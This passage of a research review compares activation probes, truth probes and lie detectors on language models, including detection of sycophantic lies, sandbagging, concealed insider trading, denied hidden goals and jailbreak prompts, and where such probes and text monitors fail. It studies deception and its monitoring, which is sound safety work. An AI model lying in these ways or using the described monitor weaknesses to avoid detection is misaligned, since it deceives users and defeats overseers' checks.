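Goodfire had not expected the SAE probes to do better, and it suggests four reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. The task was to classify single tokens rather than whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B handles less well than English. And the SAE was narrow, with eight latents per activation dimension instead of the usual 32. A wide SAE may split a concept into many specialised latents, and a small training set may then contain examples of only some of them.

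Goodfire has some evidence that the advantage of SAE probes depends on language. On data like the training data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixture of languages but not in English alone. But these runs used different SAEs, and the Japanese run also used a different version of Llama, so language was not the only difference. In another experiment, Goodfire assigned the wrong category to up to half of the personal-data tokens used in training. The SAE probes generally handled the wrong labels better, including in English.

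The classifier heads may also matter. Each step in a decision tree compares one input with a threshold. This works well for latents, which may each correspond to a concept, but poorly for raw activations, where a direction usually involves many entries and a tree needs many steps to approximate it. A linear or attention probe can combine all the entries at once. The attention probes held up better than the tree-based probes on raw activations, which fits this explanation, but they still did worse than the SAE probe, so the trees cannot account for the whole difference.

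A probe trained on synthetic data may learn the style of the model that wrote the data. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on a handful of real ones. Doubling the number of examples raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.104 on average. Multiplying it by ten or twenty worked less well, and they suspect that the probes had begun to fit the generated style. An SAE probe might be less able to fit that style, unless one of its latents happens to respond to it.

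None of these conditions guarantees an advantage for SAEs. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman) tests the detection of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. SAE latents did worse than linear probes on raw activations in all four models, which had between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The gap remained under transfer, with wider SAEs, and with nonlinear classifiers.

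### Are the concepts missing?

Google DeepMind's team reported that SAE probes generalised worse at detecting harmful requests, but Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the conclusion drawn from this result. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A probe that used only a few SAE latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand.

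Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that he would have been content if the SAE probes had come close. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept for the model or because the SAE was poor.

The experiments give some support to both Marks's and Nanda's explanations. Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked on new datasets but that the search on SQuAD had missed. The selection was at fault there, which is the kind of failure Marks describes. The DeepMind team's linear probe on reconstructed activations also lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Sparse selection cannot explain that loss, which supports Nanda.

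Chanin and Garriga-Alonso can check for missing concepts directly because they use artificial activations with known features. Changing how many latents an SAE could use per input did not close its gap with supervised probes. With few active latents, the SAE missed many occurrences of the true features, and allowing more reduced the misses but increased false positives.

This is partly because they gave the SAEs 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, assuming that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts. An SAE with fewer latents than features can rebuild activations more accurately by mixing features that tend to occur together, but a mixed latent is a worse detector of any one of them. In their tests, the type of SAE that rebuilt activations most accurately had poor latents. Rahman likewise blames the training objective, which rewards accurate rebuilding. However, the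 concepts in a real model may be quite different in number and arrangement from those in the simulation.

Marks proposed what he considered a fairer test, in which a person who understands the latents decides which ones a classifier may use. This could help where a spurious cue is known but no labelled data separates it from the true signal. In one of his examples, a classifier of people's professions relied on gender, and removing the gender latents corrected it. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. A similar method in the 113-dataset study, in which a language model chose the latents to remove, had produced only small gains.

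### When a linear label stops being linear

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that ordinary linear probes fail on new combinations of concepts because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

Suppose that a model represents three concepts in activations with only two entries. Their strengths *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ lie between 0 and 1, and at most two are above zero at once. Each concept has its own direction, and the activation is their sum:

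*h* = *z*₁(1, 0) + *z*₂(0, 1) + *z*₃(−1, −1) = (*z*₁ − *z*₃, *z*₂ − *z*₃)

The label is positive when *z*₁ is above 0.5, so it is linear in the concepts. In the training data, the first and third concepts never occur together. When the first and second occur, the first entry of *h* is *z*₁. When the second and third occur, it is −*z*₃, which is never above zero. A probe that thresholds the first entry at 0.5 therefore classifies every training example correctly.

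When the first and third concepts occur together, with *z*₁ = 0.9 and *z*₃ = 0.8, the activation is (0.1, −0.8). The label is positive, but the first entry is only 0.1, so the probe misses this example. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe catches only a quarter of the positives in this combination. No other linear probe works for every combination, because the examples with the first and second concepts require a boundary where the first entry equals 0.5, and that boundary is wrong for the first and third. If the activation had a third entry, a probe could use a direction that responds only to the first concept.

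The activation still determines which concepts are active and how strongly. Since at most two concepts can be active and strengths cannot be negative, only *z*₁ = 0.9 and *z*₃ = 0.8 produce (0.1, −0.8). For each activation, sparse coding runs a separate search for a few concepts whose directions add up to it. An SAE replaces the search with a single encoder step learned from its training data.

In the paper's simulations, sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe at larger scales. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a full search did not help, because many of the directions the SAE had learned were wrong. This further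 supports Nanda's suspicion that SAEs fail to find the right concepts.

There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for the SAE. All eight tests were in-distribution, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. The two-entry example also exaggerates the interference, since directions can overlap much less when an activation has thousands of entries. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation, linear probes detected features very accurately even with over 20 times as many features as dimensions, although that test did not hold back any combinations either.

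## Truth probes tested on other datasets

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements that are easy to check, such as which country a city is in, and hope to use them on claims that are harder to check. Some tests of this only insert "not" into the training statements, while others use less similar data, such as arithmetic, news summaries and flattery. In some tests the label records whether a statement the model reads is true, and in others it records whether the model's own answer to a question is correct.

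### Negated statements

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained small neural networks on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Networks trained on several topics also worked on a topic left out of training. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) repeated the experiment and then negated the test statements. Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy" depend on the same fact, so the networks had learned something other than truth, or something in addition to it.

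Marks and Tegmark (2023) had both successes and failures in *The Geometry of Truth*, where they used difference-of-means probes on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Garg later trained wording-only classifiers, which use short sequences of words and characters, on the same training statements and scored them on the same test sets. The table gives accuracies, with guessing at 0.50:

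| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the probes used more than vocabulary, because the wording of the training statements didn't help with translations. In the last row, the wording-only classifier got every test statement wrong because the wording of the numbers predicts the label in both datasets, but in opposite directions. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the classifier scores 0.97 to 0.99. The 13B probe made almost the same mistakes on the test statements, so it may have learned a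 similar rule.

A judge that knows Spanish would be a stronger baseline for the translations, because it could check them by reading them.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by using two directions instead of one. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their account then amounts to

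activation = average + *t* *g* + *t* *p* *m* + noise

where *g* is a direction for truth in general and *m* is a direction whose relation to truth flips under negation. For statements about cities, the product *t* *p* is +1 whenever the city is in the country named. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, while "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so the product is +1 for both. In affirmative statements, a match between city and country is the same thing as truth, and the training labels cannot separate *g* from *m*.

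If all the training statements are affirmative, the true and false ones differ on average by 2(*g* + *m*), so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction *g* + *m*. Negated statements differ by 2(*g* − *m*). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is therefore

(*g* + *m*) · 2(*g* − *m*) = 2(‖*g*‖² − ‖*m*‖²)

The probe works on negated statements if *g* is longer than *m*, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and swaps true and false if *m* is longer. If half the training statements are negated, *m* cancels out and the probe learns *g* alone. This fits the second row of the table, where probes trained on both affirmative and negated city statements worked on negated translations.

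A probe can also learn to detect whether a statement is affirmative instead of whether it is true. This happens when most of the training statements that contain "not" are false, because a direction that encodes only whether a statement is negated then separates the true statements from the false ones.

### The choice of layer and model

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative ones. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

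The two-direction account explains this reversal. At layer 7, *m* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers *g* accounted for the larger share. The early layers seem to encode the association between Paris and France before the model has combined it with the word "not". The early and middle layers would have looked equally good in a test on affirmative statements alone.

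Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They passed on four in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version.

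The choice of layer may explain some of these failures. For the Llama-3.1-8B models, Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found *g* and *m* equally strong, so probes on a deeper layer might have passed on more topics. However, probes from about the same layers of Llama-2-7B failed on every topic, so the model matters too. A larger model doesn't guarantee success either, since in Marks and Tegmark's test on negated cities, the probe on the 70B model did much worse than the one on the 13B model.

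Bao and colleagues also checked that their probes were not creating the truth signal themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original model.

Probes may also transfer poorly to statements that take more work to verify. Poulis and colleagues used statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained usable information, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction for it. The shorter lists may not require counting, because the model can check each of the two cities. The longer lists also make the statements longer, and Poulis and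 colleagues could not rule out that length affected the result.

Transfer was much better in the opposite direction, from arithmetic to simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements, including the negated ones. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly, but its AUROC rose to 0.96 when a question such as "Is the following correct?" came before each statement in both training and testing. On simple city statements, probes trained with and without the question learned almost orthogonal directions, and a probe trained without it sometimes failed at particular layers when the question was added.

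### Training on one dataset or on 41

The tests so far used short statements built from a few templates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many earlier studies had used for the same purpose. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat a question with a right or wrong answer, and trained the probes to tell whether the answer was right. They then tested the probes on eight other datasets, which contained trivia and science questions, news summaries, and texts to complete with a sensible ending.

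Liu and colleagues compared the probes with two methods that use text. They asked the same model whether each answer was correct, after showing it a few labelled examples, and they fine-tuned the whole model on the probes' training data. They later repeated the test with training data from 41 datasets, none of which came from the same kinds of task as the eight test sets. The table gives accuracies in percent, with guessing at 50:

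| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on eight others | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

The logistic regression probe was 19 points more accurate than asking the model on TruthfulQA, but 9 points less accurate on the other datasets. The fine-tuned model lost about as much accuracy as the probes, so the cause was not specific to activations. The probes and the fine-tuned model had both learned something about TruthfulQA that did not apply elsewhere, while asking the model worked equally well on TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

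Training on many datasets put the probes ahead of asking the model again. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. But the fine-tuned model gained even more. Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Clymer and colleagues, had favoured simple probes over fine-tuning out of distribution, and Liu and colleagues found the same when they trained on a single task. As they added tasks, fine-tuning did clearly better than the probes.

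The probes' lead over asking the model was smaller when the model answered better. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the difference-of-means probe led by 6 points. On Llama-2-13B-chat, which was better at judging answers, it led by only 1 point (73.9% against 72.7%). On Mistral-7B, a base model without chat training, it led by 18 points, but by only 13 over a better baseline, the probability of the answer. All three models date from 2023, so a current judge would be a much harder baseline to beat.

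Many of the datasets come with right answers only, and for most of these Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write convincing wrong ones. A trained classifier could also do well, even on a new task, by recognising GPT-4-turbo's style, whereas a model asked whether an answer is correct is unlikely to rely on style. When the training data included the test datasets, the fine-tuned model was 99% accurate on one set of news summaries and 96% on another. Such high scores from a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that it identified the false summaries by something other than factual accuracy.

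Bao and colleagues got more encouraging results from simple training data. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with short factual statements and applied them to exam and trivia questions. On the exam questions, these probes generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. They also used one probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. Overall, 55.3% of the sampled answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues did not test whether asking the model to judge its answers in words would have filtered them as well.

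### Directions that look unrelated

Azizian and colleagues at Apple argued that truth has a different direction for each task. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used a judge to label each answer correct or incorrect. They then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other models gave similar results.

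Probes transferred between datasets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between subjects such as biology and mathematics. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for orthogonal ones. The similarity was above 0.7 between two of the general-knowledge datasets and below 0.5 for most pairs. For probes trained with an L1 penalty, the overlap between the entries with nonzero weight was below 15% for most pairs.

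Low cosine similarity between two probes is weaker evidence of separate truth directions than it seems. Suppose the first entry of an activation carries the truth signal and has a variance of 1, while the second and third entries each have a variance of 0.0001. Two probes with directions (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. But they give almost the same scores to every example, because their large weights multiply entries that are nearly constant.

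Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that takes this into account. For two probe directions *w*₁ and *w*₂, it is

(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂) / (√(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁) √(*w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In the example, it equals 1/1.0025, or 0.998. Across their datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. They found near-zero cosine similarity even between probes that transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99.

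The 98% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on that kind of data and ranks it almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores must also rank it well. The measure helps to explain a failure of transfer but can't predict one in advance, because training the second probe requires labels from the new dataset.

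Azizian and colleagues' transfer results do not depend on cosine similarity. They also trained probes on six of the seven datasets and tested them on the remaining one. These probes still performed well below a probe trained on the target dataset. A more complex classifier, which routed each example to some of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

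They then tried to make the probes safe to use on a new task by adjusting the threshold so that no more than 30% of wrong answers passed as correct. With the default threshold, the probes passed 34% of wrong answers on average, but the rate varied so much between test tasks that its 80th percentile was 69%. A method designed for calibration across several tasks reduced these figures to 9% and 23%. However, it made the threshold stricter without correcting the probes' direction, and the share of correct answers they passed also fell, from 52% to 24%.

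### Flattery and inverted expectations

Ying and colleagues tested probes on more kinds of truth in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write about 1,200 claims, half of them true, on each of four subjects: definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction. A fifth dataset, adapted from earlier work, covered ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of the five datasets worked on the other four. They also worked on some of the tests of strategic deception from earlier studies, in which the model itself lies to achieve a goal.

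Some of this transfer could come from wording. Gemini made the false claims by changing the true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". If "not" is more common in the false claims of all four datasets, a probe that detects negation would transfer between them. Ying and colleagues varied the changes to limit such cues, but a wording-only classifier like Garg's would show how strong the remaining cues are. Negation is less likely to explain the transfer to ethics, because there the model judges a described action with "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and either reply can be true.

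Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with an introduction in which a user with impressive credentials favours one answer. In the positive examples, the model switches from its first answer to the user's. In the negative examples, the user favours the model's first answer and the model keeps it.

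The truth probes still failed when Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In that version, every sycophantic answer is false and every other answer is true, which addresses the objection that a truth probe need not detect agreement with an expert because agreeing is not lying. The multiple-choice format may have contributed to the failure, since the claims in the training data were plain sentences.

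Training the models to act as assistants may also have contributed. Before this training, truth probes on two Llama models had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophancy data. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when Ying and colleagues used a stronger penalty on the probes' weights.

The definition of a lie does affect the result in another dataset, where the model is given the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A false statement follows this instruction, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary truth datasets. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored only about 0.55 on the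 role-play data. If they had tracked literal truth there, they would have scored close to 0 because the labels are reversed, so the role-play prompt had disrupted what they measured.

### A shared direction or a sum of separate ones

Despite these failures, a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which training on one dataset usually fails to find. They propose that some directions are useful for every kind of truth, some for several and some for only one.

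An example with three coordinates shows how this can work. The first entry carries a truth signal that two tasks share, with an average of +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second entry averages +2 and −2 in task A and is uninformative in task B. The third does the same for task B and is uninformative in task A. Each entry has independent noise with standard deviation 1. A probe trained on task A learns the direction (1, 2, 0), and one trained on task B learns (1, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is only 0.2, although both use the shared signal. A difference-of-means probe trained on equal amounts of both tasks learns (1, 1, 1). The table gives the AUROC of each probe, including on a new task C in which only the shared signal is informative:

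| Test data | Trained on A: (1, 2, 0) | Trained on A and B: (1, 1, 1) | Shared signal only: (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Task B | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Task C | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The joint probe works well on both training tasks even though most of its score there comes from the task-specific entries. Without the shared signal, a joint probe with direction (0, 1, 1) would still have an AUROC of 0.98 on tasks A and B, but it would do no better than guessing on task C. A probe can therefore perform well on every dataset in its training mixture even if its direction is just a sum of separate task-specific directions.

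Azizian and colleagues found evidence of such sums. A probe made by adding together the weights of seven separately trained probes did about as well on the seven tasks as one trained on all of them at once. Ying and colleagues found that pushing a smaller model's activations along the task-specific directions made it favour correct answers slightly more on average, while pushing them along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggest a similar explanation, that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

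Ying and colleagues showed that task-specific directions exist. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. They then removed further directions common to smaller groups of datasets, and trained probes on single datasets using what was left of the activations. These probes were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others.

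Tasks outside the training mixture give clearer evidence of whether a general direction exists. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe was 69% accurate on such tasks, compared with 79% when the training data included the test datasets. The 69% is well above chance, which suggests that the tasks share some signal, though this may be a cue such as GPT-4-turbo's style. The 10-point gap shows that a good part of the probe's performance was specific to the task. Azizian and colleagues' results were worse, possibly because they had only six datasets to train on, most of them unlike the one left out.

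### Correct answers and surface cues

*LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (Haller et al., 2025) found that truth probes were also sensitive to paraphrases and typos. These changes don't affect whether a statement is true, though a typo could make it harder for the model to recall the fact.

A probe trained to predict whether the model's own answer is correct may rely on the answer's length or style. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such cues by changing the labels. They had three small models (2 to 3 billion parameters) answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly described the answer. The four combinations of a correct or wrong answer with "True" or "False" are equally common, so neither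 the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

For comparison, they trained conventional probes to predict correctness from the last token of the answer, with no word added. Both kinds of probe were small neural networks. They then tested the probes, without retraining, on HaluEval, another set of questions, and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The AUROCs were as follows, with the conventional probe's score second in each pair:

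| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, the conventional probe did better on TriviaQA but worse on both new datasets, which is consistent with it having learned cues specific to TriviaQA. The evidence is less clear for Qwen, whose conventional probe was already weak on TriviaQA. The two kinds of probe differ in the tokens they use as well as in their labels. The added word may prompt the model to evaluate the answer. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a question about correctness similarly changed the probes' directions. Training a conventional probe at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from that of the token.

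The new labels do not remove every cue. If short answers are more often correct, for example, a probe can predict agreement whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False", without any information about the facts. A linear probe can't combine two separate features like this, but a neural network can, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have done so. The best linear probes, which correct for covariance, transferred to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval. However, the language model may already have combined the two features in the activations given to the probe.

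Performance on TriviaQA also poorly predicted how much of the activation a probe needed on PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's activations from 2,304 numbers to 16 and retrained the probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.68 on HaluEval, but on PopQA the probe was no longer distinguishable from guessing. With 256 numbers, it did as well on PopQA as with the full activation. Similarly, the DeepMind team's linear probe on SAE-rebuilt activations lost almost no performance on familiar prompts but much more on new ones.

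PopQA is difficult partly because of its labels. Many of its questions contain ambiguous names, and the models often responded with a question about which person or thing the user meant. These clarifying questions made up 22% of Llama's responses and 16% of Qwen's, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. The automatic scoring counted them as wrong answers, although they contain no factual error. The probes' training data also included very few of them.

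Bhandari and colleagues compare their probes only with other probes, so their results do not show whether activations were needed. Two obvious baselines are the model's stated confidence and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. Semantic entropy would have required little extra work, because they had already sampled 32 answers to every question.

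## Detecting lies: probes against readers of the transcript

Researchers can score a truth probe using only the facts, but to score a lie detector they also need to know what the model believes, because a model that says something false may be mistaken. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, is a large collection of tests for lie detectors. It takes a model's belief to be whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues.

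With this definition, the transcript may not contain the evidence a judge needs. If a tool returns an error and the assistant reports success, anyone who reads the transcript can catch the lie. But if two models deny having a hidden goal that researchers trained into only one of them, the same sentence is a lie from one model and honest from the other. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call such lies introspective in *Telling FIBS*.

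A probe could have an advantage at detecting lies, because activations depend on what the model has learned as well as on the text. However, models rarely lie unprompted, so researchers usually get training examples by telling a model to lie, which makes the instruction a spurious cue.

The labels are also uncertain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that showing what a model believes is itself a kind of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that researchers could already expose in some other way, and these may be easier to detect than other lies.

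### Probes trained on instructed lies

The deception probe that later studies most often test comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as pairs in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to tell the two apart from the activations at the reply's tokens. It skips the last five tokens, so it might use "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe is meant to detect an intention to deceive, but its training labels show only which instruction the model received.

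The probe still transferred well in the original tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as sandbagging and insider trading, where the model conceals an illegal trade.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all harmless replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed.

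These two thresholds can differ a lot. Suppose that 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each and score low, while two have five tokens each and score high. The two short replies supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so a threshold set on tokens can flag both, giving a false-positive rate of 2% over replies. With the corrected threshold, recall on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake does not affect the AUROC.

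The probe also did much worse on other models and datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B, its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On the part of the MASK benchmark where a model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and the probe flagged its truthful reply to an airline executive who asked whether the company knew about software faults before two crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of ordinary fiction.

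### Judges that read the model's reasoning

Cooney and colleagues compared this kind of probe with a judge on a new set of instructed lies. They asked open models trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and used 128 system prompts to encourage either honesty or lying. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read everything except the system prompt. For many models this included the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

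A third detector came from the 2023 paper *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which proposed asking the model unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie. A logistic regression predicts whether the model lied from the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the detector needs labelled examples but no activations.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest replies that a detector correctly passes. Guessing gets 0.5.

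| Model | Judge | Probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Range over 28 other models | 0.74–0.99 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.74–0.94 |

The judge beat the probe on 28 models. The four exceptions are older models that do not write out their reasoning. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, can presumably recognise most wrong answers to trivia questions, but without reasoning to read, it can't easily tell a lie from a mistake. It was also allowed to call a reply a lie only when it was nearly certain, and a lower threshold might have helped.

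The unrelated questions did about as well as the probe, so the probe's lead on these four models does not show that activations were necessary. A practical weakness of the questions, reported in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, is that different situations can need different thresholds, and setting them takes labelled data.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A developer who already uses a text monitor may care less about which method is better alone than about whether adding a probe helps. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measure this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. The boost is

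boost = score of the text monitor with the probe − score of the text monitor alone

A probe with a high AUROC can have a boost of zero if it catches the same lies as the monitor and raises the same false alarms. A weaker probe can help if it makes different errors. Suppose the monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 and the probe 0.75, and both scores are normally distributed with equal variance and independent errors. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.93, a boost of 0.03.

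*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the probes that Parrack and colleagues tested as weakly outperforming black-box methods.

Goyal and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They first gave a classifier only the text of the question and reply, then added a summary of the reply's log-probabilities, and then added activations one layer at a time. They trained it on replies from Liars' Bench in which the system prompt had told the model to lie or to be honest. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 training examples, the AUROC was 0.90 without activations and 0.98 with activations from one layer.

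This gain is large, but the comparison favours activations in two ways. The text input was a compressed count of tokens, so the baseline was closer to a word-count classifier than to a judge. The baseline also never received the system prompt, whereas the activations may have carried traces of the instruction to lie, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.

The results on other kinds of lie suggest that such traces mattered. With every layer available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on instructed lies to 0.67 on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. On one of these, the classifier did best with text and log-probabilities, and adding activations made it worse. When activations were available, more training examples kept improving performance on instructed lies but slightly lowered average transfer to the other kinds.

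### Results by kind of lie

Liars' Bench has 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that a judge reading the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, and that probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance on most datasets at the benchmark's threshold. But the judge could not detect lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, because nothing in the transcript shows what the model knows.

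Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give results for four of the datasets. They trained logistic regression probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using paired truthful and dishonest replies from another collection, and read the activations at two depths. For comparison, they trained a probe on half of each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. The table gives AUROCs, with the shallower layer first:

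| What the model does when it lies | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the opposite of its usual self-description | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
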